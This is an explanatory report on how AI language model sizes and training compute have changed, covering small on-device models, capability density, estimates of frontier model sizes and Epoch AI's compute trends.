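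One method that needs no larger teacher is reinforcement learning on the small model itself. Aigazine reports that Liquid AI improved an experimental model with 2.6 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. By the company's figures, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 24.73 to 44.40, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 33.84 to 41.31. The method works best where software can check the answer, and the model has to succeed at least occasionally because the training strengthens successful attempts.

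Teachers can also be the same size as the student. According to a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Liquid AI made several copies of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B and trained each to specialise in one field. The student then attempted tasks from every field, and the relevant specialist gave it feedback on each token. This combined the specialists' skills in one model without using a larger model at that stage.

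Training a small model on better data can be hard to distinguish from distillation. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes how Liquid AI trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on synthetic reasoning data before using reinforcement learning. Synthetic data often comes from a more capable model, in which case the small model still depends on a larger one.

### Capability density

All these methods are meant to get more ability from each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how quickly ability per parameter is rising. Its measure, capability density, is the size a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the given model's actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

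To find the equivalent size, the researchers trained small reference models, the largest with about 0.8 billion parameters. They fitted a curve relating model size to loss on the answers to five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. They then used more capable models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. For a given model, they worked backwards from its score through both curves to calculate the size of reference model that would match it, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

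They applied this to 29 open models, most of them released since early 2023, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B from September 2023 with 35% of the parameters.

Part of this improvement comes from more training. The researchers attribute the rise largely to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The scaling equation with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants implies that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens predicts text as well as a 21-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would therefore have a density of about 2.7 even without better data or techniques. Developers have been using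 much more training compute per parameter (overtraining), so rising density does not mean that compute has stopped mattering.

The rate is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some models may have seen test questions in training, which would inflate their density. The reference models were also tiny, so the equivalent sizes of larger models are extrapolations.

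The study also compared pruned or distilled models with their larger originals. Surprisingly, only Gemma 2 9B was denser, meaning that it had more ability per parameter. The rest, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, took less computing power to run than their originals but had lost proportionally more ability than size. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained these models for long enough.

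### Why facts resist compression

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a phone-sized model will eventually match any given large model in reasoning, as the Densing Law seems to imply, but not in stored facts. A procedure such as long division is short, and a model that has learned it can apply it to any number of sums. With better training, a model can learn a more compact version. The year a particular bridge opened can't be worked out from anything else, so a model either stores it or lacks it.

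The facts a model stores take up space in its parameters. Li cites earlier estimates that a language model can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking the right founding year from about 500 plausible ones takes around 9 bits, and a better design can't reduce that number by much.

These estimates also suggest a limit to quantisation. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model could hold 54 billion bits of facts. The 1-bit version of Bonsai has only about 30 billion bits for everything, including reasoning and grammar. If the memory of the original model, Qwen3.6, was nearly full, quantisation must have removed some of its knowledge. However, the 2-bit figure comes from idealised training, and nobody knows how full Qwen3.6's memory was.

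Li tested the argument with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many asked for founding years, and others asked for a computer scientist's field and an example of their work. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained about 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. Apple's design may benefit from this, since it can store the facts of a fairly large model and run at the speed of a small one.

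The test of the Densing Law used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the figure Li used, a new model should score as well on factual knowledge as a model twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the size added about 4.5 percentage points in this sample, so scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by about 0.13 points a month, and the margin of error includes zero. A recent model with 8 billion parameters scores about the same on these facts as an older model of the same size.

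Li also analysed published scores on standard tests in the same way. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though just 10 models had suitable results.

This is a single-author preprint with some weaknesses. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing strength, and dropped any that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. Five of the six are open-weight models in ascending order of size, so the filter favours questions that larger models answer better. A model that declines to guess also scores lower than one that guesses luckily, even if they know the same amount. The Densing Law describes the densest model at each date, whereas Li measured the trend across all models. The study is therefore better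 evidence that the law doesn't extend to obscure facts than that the law is wrong, and Li accepts the law for reasoning.

A model can also look facts up. With a search tool, a model on a phone doesn't need to store the opening year of every bridge, provided that it searches when it lacks a fact and can evaluate what it finds. But search usually needs a connection and sends the query off the device, which gives up offline use and privacy, two of the main attractions of a local model.

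### A small model that acts well and knows little

Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, released in October 2026, shows the same pattern in a single product. It has 1.7 billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB at four bits per parameter. *Introducing LFM3* (Liquid AI, 2026), the source of the figures below, compares it with Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model more than five times its size.

| Test | What it measures | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
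|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | Calling software tools | 71.39 | 62.83 |
| WebArena-Verified | Completing tasks in a web browser | 38.42 | 28.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 43.40 | 51.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 63.37 | 80.40 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Recalling facts | 7.07 | 13.17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions | 7.17 | 16.41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with search | 13.90 | 17.50 |

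The smaller model is better at operating tools and browsers but worse at science and recall. Search nearly doubles its score on Humanity's Last Exam and narrows its gap with the larger model from 9 points to less than 4. GPQA Diamond requires both knowledge and reasoning, so the recall test is clearer evidence about factual knowledge.

A comparison with Liquid AI's previous model, LFM2.5-2.6B, fits Li's argument even better. LFM3-1.7B has 35% fewer parameters, yet it averages 49.37 across the company's tests, compared with 31.55 for the older model. Its factual recall is slightly lower, at 7.07 compared with 8.75. The new model is also much more likely to decline a question instead of guessing, which may account for some of the difference. This caution suits a small model, since a phone assistant does less harm by declining a question than by inventing an answer.

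LFM3-1.7B took a lot of compute to train for its size. Liquid AI used 22 trillion tokens in initial training, which comes to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is more than a quarter of the training compute of Llama 2 70B, which is about 40 times larger.

### On an actual phone

Benchmark scores leave out waiting time, heat and battery use. In August 2026, before LFM3 appeared, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* reported tests of 41 quantised models, of which 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* says a model qualifies if it fits within 8 GB, including the memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. The overall score averages five tests, covering tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. Liquid AI, which makes several of the models, measured the speeds. This is a conflict of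 interest, although Artificial Analysis says it independently validated the method.

Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B tied for first place with 63 points. LFM2.5-2.6B used 2.3 GB of memory and took 8.0 seconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and write 256 tokens, while Nanbeige4.2-3B used 4.0 GB and took 21.4 seconds. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61, took more than 25 seconds and used 6.9 GB, which leaves little room for anything else on a 12 GB phone.

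The ranking depends heavily on how long the user will wait. In the main results, a model could use up to about 16,000 tokens for the prompt, its reasoning and its answer. When Artificial Analysis instead limited each answer to what the phone could generate in one minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell from 63 to 18 and Qwen3.5-9B from 61 to 14, because they ran out of time before they finished reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a billion parameters per token, scored highest with 47. Small models have gained much of their recent ability by reasoning for longer, but phones are poorly suited to long reasoning. At 55 tokens a second, generating 64,000 tokens would take about twenty minutes, and a context that long does not fit in the phone's memory.

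All the models were weak on knowledge, and the best one on the iPhone answered only 15% of the factual questions correctly. Artificial Analysis left out the long, multi-step tasks that it uses to compare frontier models, because small models finish them so rarely that their scores cluster near zero. Liquid AI later reported that LFM3-1.7B scored 12.92 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 17.98 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the tests left out.

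## Why did leading models shrink after GPT-4, and have they stayed small?

The leading models seem to have shrunk for a while after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, even though a data centre can spread a model over many chips and so doesn't face a phone's hard limit on memory. This was probably because developers had to serve far more users than they had expected. The largest models have since grown again in total parameters, but they use only a small fraction of those parameters for each token.

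### Estimating size from speed and price

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives the most commonly used number, a reported 1.8 trillion. In December 2024, Erdil calculated that if this trend had continued, the best models would have had close to 10 trillion. He estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

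His first clue came from open-weight models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both scored better overall than the original GPT-4. For closed models, he estimated size from speed and price, since a model with fewer active parameters can generate text faster and more cheaply. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million.

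Erdil then estimated how fast, and at what price, a company could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. To match GPT-4o's speed and leave room for a profit, the model had to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or 200 billion parameters. He warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15. At that speed and price, a very efficient operator might just have broken even serving the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a good profit on a smaller model, which he guessed had 400 billion parameters.

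One weakness is that the scaled-down versions keep GPT-4's design. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token, it could have been just as fast with more parameters in total. Li's test of obscure facts, which is a better guide to total size, suggests a smaller difference. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which would make GPT-4 only about 1.6 times as large. Each size estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, so Erdil's figures could still be right. GPT-4o was almost certainly cheaper to run than GPT-4, but an eightfold difference in total size is much less certain.

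### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

The first cause Erdil lists is demand. Until early 2023, developers chose the model size that gave the best result for a fixed amount of training compute. Then ChatGPT became popular, and running models became a large part of developers' costs. That made it worthwhile to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than would make the best use of training compute.

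Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of inference to the Chinchilla scaling law. They counted the compute a model uses over its whole life:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. T is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including both input and output. Serving a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. If a developer trains a smaller model on more data to reach the same quality, the extra training happens only once, while the smaller model saves computation on every token served.

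Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, using less rounded exponents (a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658), its removable error is 0.1567, of which 0.0815 comes from limited size and 0.0752 from limited data. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size part to 0.1037. To keep the total the same, the data part has to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion training tokens.

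The smaller model therefore needs 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP of training instead of 5.9 × 10²³, about 30% more. It then uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token served, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in a little over eight months.

The same calculation for a 20-billion-parameter model shows how the best size depends on use. All three models in the table have the same predicted loss, and the last four columns are in units of 10²³ FLOP.

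| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | After 1 trillion tokens served | After 10 trillion | After 50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 75.9 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 42.7 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 39.5 |

The largest model is the cheapest choice for a lightly used service. The middle one is cheapest at 10 trillion tokens, and the smallest becomes cheaper only after about 39 trillion. A developer has to choose the size before training, so the choice depends on a forecast of demand. According to Erdil, demand after GPT-4 probably far exceeded what providers had expected, which would explain why the next models were designed so differently.

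Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models keep improving with so much data. They trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, but a scaling equation fitted only to ordinary runs, with up to about 100 tokens per parameter, overestimated how much the extra data would help. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table is near that limit, at 104 tokens per parameter. The 20-billion-parameter model has about 810, so it would probably need even more data than the table lists, and would take longer to make up for the extra training.

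The equation also implies a minimum size. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the error from limited size alone would exceed 0.1567, so no amount of data could bring the model level with Chinchilla. That minimum is about 15% of Chinchilla's size, and the percentage is nearly the same for any model trained with the most efficient split of compute between size and data. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 in roughly this way, overtraining alone could not have produced an equally good model an eighth (12.5%) of its size. Either better data and techniques also contributed, or GPT-4o was larger than Erdil thought.

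### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

Erdil mentions distillation alongside overtraining, and thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. If so, the companies had trained larger models than the best ones they were selling at the time, and anyone who looked only at products would have underestimated how large models had become.

His second cause is the Chinchilla result. Developers who followed the earlier scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues trained large models on relatively little data, and when they switched to the Chinchilla approach, they built smaller models for the same compute. That switch could happen only once, so it gives no reason to expect further shrinkage.

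The third cause is the arrival of reasoning models. When a model only had to keep up with a human reader, extra speed had little benefit. But a reasoning model might write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, so it would generate eleven times as many tokens for the same visible answer. This makes small models, which generate tokens faster, more attractive.

The fourth reason is synthetic data. A developer can use compute to generate good training text, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo generated games of Go by playing against itself. Total training compute can then rise without a larger model or dataset. The 6ND formula leaves out this compute because it counts only the operations used to learn from the text.

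All four explanations could be true even if larger models were still improving, and in three of them (overtraining, reasoning and synthetic data) developers spend more compute on a model of a given size. However, the explanations come from an outsider, and the companies have not published the usage and cost figures that would show how much each one mattered.

### More parameters in total, fewer at work

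Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, are no longer shrinking in total parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026) give the sizes of the French company's last two flagships. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has increased the size of its models faster. All Things How's *Kimi K2.6* lists 1 trillion parameters for the model Moonshot offered in spring 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion for its successor.

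| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | November 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion |

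Kimi K3 is one of several models with more than a trillion parameters. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 had already reached 1.6 trillion, and that MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot called K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion class when it published the model's parameters on 27 July.

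Active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, have not grown with total size. Mistral's flagship has more than eight times as many parameters as it did in 2024 but uses fewer than half as many for each token. Even K3 uses only about a quarter as many per token as Llama 3.1 405B.

The lifetime equation helps to explain this. N counts only the active parameters, so a developer can add experts, giving the model room to store more facts, with little extra computation per token. The memory these experts need is less of a problem in a data centre than on a phone, because many users share one copy of the model. Developers who expect heavy use therefore still have a reason to keep the number of active parameters small, but they no longer need to keep the total small.

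### Have Erdil's forecasts come true?

In the same analysis, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

The sizes of leading models are hard to check because companies keep them secret and outside estimates disagree. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates size from how well models remember famous texts. Nikolić gave each model short passages from 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. Larger models get more of these right, so Nikolić used the results from 19 open-weight models of known size to estimate the smallest size each closed model could plausibly have.

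The method gave valid minimums for all 16 mixture-of-experts models whose true size was public, but some were far too low to be useful. The minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and for one model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion. For closed models, these minimums can be compared with the estimates Li derived from obscure facts.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range | Nikolić's minimum |
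|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | not tested |

Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14.6 points higher on Li's test when it reasoned before answering. By the usual relation between score and size, that gain would correspond to a model eight times larger, though its parameters had not changed. Refusals also distort the estimates. Li attributes Claude Opus 4.8's low estimate of 236 billion parameters to the model declining more questions.

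The first forecast was probably right. Li's scale would put GPT-4 itself at only about 620 billion parameters, so the fairest comparison is between the two generations' scores on the same test. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, below Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning (70.7%), GPT-5 (76.5%), Grok-4 (76.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%), all released in 2025. Without reasoning, Opus 4.1 scored well below GPT-4, so the evidence for Anthropic's model is weak. The evidence is clearest for Grok-4, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters as nearly 90 times smaller than Grok-4, which implies that Grok-4 has just under 3 trillion.

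The second forecast runs until about the middle of 2028 and seems to be holding so far. The central estimate of model size rose from 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. TechInsights (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 10 trillion without explaining its method, but even that would be only five times the estimate for GPT-5.

Outside estimates can be wrong even when much of a model's design is public. Before Moonshot released K3's parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that 50 billion were active. That is the total of 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of experts that each token uses. The true figure was 104 billion, because some parts of the model process every token.

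Erdil also explained why sizes might settle in a middle range. Better hardware makes larger models affordable, and a larger model should gain more than a small one when both have enough time to reason. But he calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, close to the cost of hiring a person for some tasks. He guessed that most customers would prefer models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer. Most of the estimates for the largest models of 2026 fall in that range.

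### The claim that models grow only 5% a year

In spring 2026, the market research firm Omdia reported that frontier models' parameter counts had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. News coverage turned this into a broader claim. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (April 2026) begins by saying that growth in frontier models "has slowed significantly".

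The 5% growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Omdia's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029* (2024) had already said that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021. It doesn't name a model, but Google published the Switch Transformer that month, with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Growing 5% a year from that size gives about 2 trillion parameters by 2026, not far above the largest open-weight models in spring 2026.

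The Switch Transformer is an odd starting point for a history of the frontier because it was a research model that used a tiny part of its parameters for each token. The leading general-purpose model at the time, GPT-3, was about a ninth of its size. The table shows growth from four starting points to Kimi K3, which appeared after Omdia's report.

| Starting point | Total parameters | Average growth per year to Kimi K3 |
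|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 57% |
| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 11% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 163% |

The answer changes again if we count active parameters, which fell by about three quarters from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3.

Undisclosed sizes make it harder to tell whether leading models have stayed small. In a 2025 e-book, Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell wrote that nobody had released a larger model than GPT-4 since 2023, but OpenAI had introduced GPT-4.5 that February as its largest chat model yet, without saying how large it was. Stanford HAI finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but warns that this probably understates the real growth because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. Training compute, which outsiders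 can estimate in other ways, kept rising.

Omdia does not interpret its figure as stagnation. In the release that BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reprints, Harrowell notes that earlier slowdowns came with "AI winters", periods when the whole field struggled, and says "That is clearly not the case today". He thinks much of the change comes from agents. A model that can run a program or search a database gets part of its performance from ordinary processors, which are cheaper than the chips that run the model, so it doesn't have to be as large.

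This may well be true of some recent models, but the timing fits poorly, because Omdia says growth stopped in 2021 and agents were rare until about 2024. Overtraining explains the years after GPT-4 better. Demand for agents doesn't clearly lead to smaller models either. Moonshot describes K3 as an agentic model, and Country News attributes the race to build trillion-parameter models partly to demand for systems that can work on their own.

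## Is the computing power used to train frontier models still growing?

Training compute is a better measure of frontier scaling than parameter count, which is a poor guide to how much computation went into a model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000 times in total. The evidence for this trend is reasonably good up to mid-2025. For 2026, outsiders have almost no direct figures and have to rely on clues such as how many chips the developers use.

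### How Epoch AI measures the trend

Epoch AI, which keeps a database of over 3,000 AI systems, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 4 to 6 times a year (90% confidence interval). It counts a language model as frontier if its training compute was among the five highest when it came out. The growth rate is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of these models' compute over time.

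The growth rate of training compute doesn't depend much on which models are counted. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI measured growth separately for all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies, and found that compute had recently grown 4 to 5 times a year in each group. Epoch AI also finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

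If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the 6ND formula gives the compute. For a closed model, analysts can start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation, the fraction of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 35% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 25% utilisation, they would perform over a quarter less. An error of that size hardly affects a 10,000-fold growth trend, but it can reverse the ranking of two models trained with similar amounts of computing power.

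Two well-known models provide a rough check. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or growth of about 4× per year. From GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to Grok 4, the growth is 4.2× per year. Both rates are near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, perhaps because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were unusually large for their dates, which makes later growth look slower.

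If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ at fourfold growth. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a 2026 frontier model that could test either figure. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports limited data on closed models after early 2025. The fivefold rate has therefore been measured only up to 2025, and applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

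### The largest models were not always the best

Because Epoch AI defines the frontier by compute, its trend could miss a slowdown among the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Threefold growth over that period is only about 1.6 times a year. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used well over three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform their rivals.

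GPT-5 is the most striking evidence that frontier scaling slowed for a time. Each whole-numbered generation of GPT had previously used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

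Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers divided their compute. Pretraining is training on a large body of text, and post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use much more post-training compute effectively, which produced the first reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little before.

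Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with a much smaller training run.

OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would presumably have been better still. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training needs specially prepared tasks and data, and many experiments, which take longer on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

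All of this is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the timing. It also implies that the saving was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. The next tenfold increase would multiply the compute for the whole run by more than five. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that growth in training compute would probably return to its earlier rate, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

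### Did GPT-6 reverse the decline?

The forecast looks right, judging by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describing the model's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision.

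Neither source gives the total FLOP or the length of the run. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for 100 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 50% more than was used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI thinks cost slightly more to train than GPT-4.5. But it is less than a quarter of the 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP expected by September 2026 if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4. At the same speed, the chips would need more than 14 months to reach that figure. OpenAI may have used many more than 100,000 chips, or trained partly at 8-bit precision, which can double the speed. What is known about Astra fits a return to larger training runs, but doesn't show whether those runs are back on the fivefold trend.

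Another clue is the loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97 because OpenAI measured them on different data, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not seen in training.

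According to a footnote in Pachocki's post, the loss began to fall much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports his warning that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The recent fall must therefore have another cause, most likely better pretraining. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that developers would return to pretraining once post-training became expensive.

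However, both better methods and more compute can lower the loss, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

### More chips, but not only for training

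Developers have more computing capacity than they did. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
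| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

The last figure could be from 1.25 to 2.2 million, but even the low end would be about 12 times the 2023 estimate. Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as OpenAI, and Anthropic had 1.2 million.

A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running at 35% utilisation, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. It could complete the run extrapolated for December 2026, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in a little over three months. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could complete it in less than four months. A run of that size is therefore physically possible, but SpaceXAI rents out part of its capacity to other companies, and no developer can devote its whole fleet to one model for months.

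One reason is that the same chips serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). The R&D half covers much more than training the models OpenAI releases. Researchers also use it to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that the public never sees.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of developers' R&D compute spending goes to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, they estimated about $500 million out of $5 billion. They also studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They compared each company's disclosed spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released in the same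 period.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are approximate. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations.

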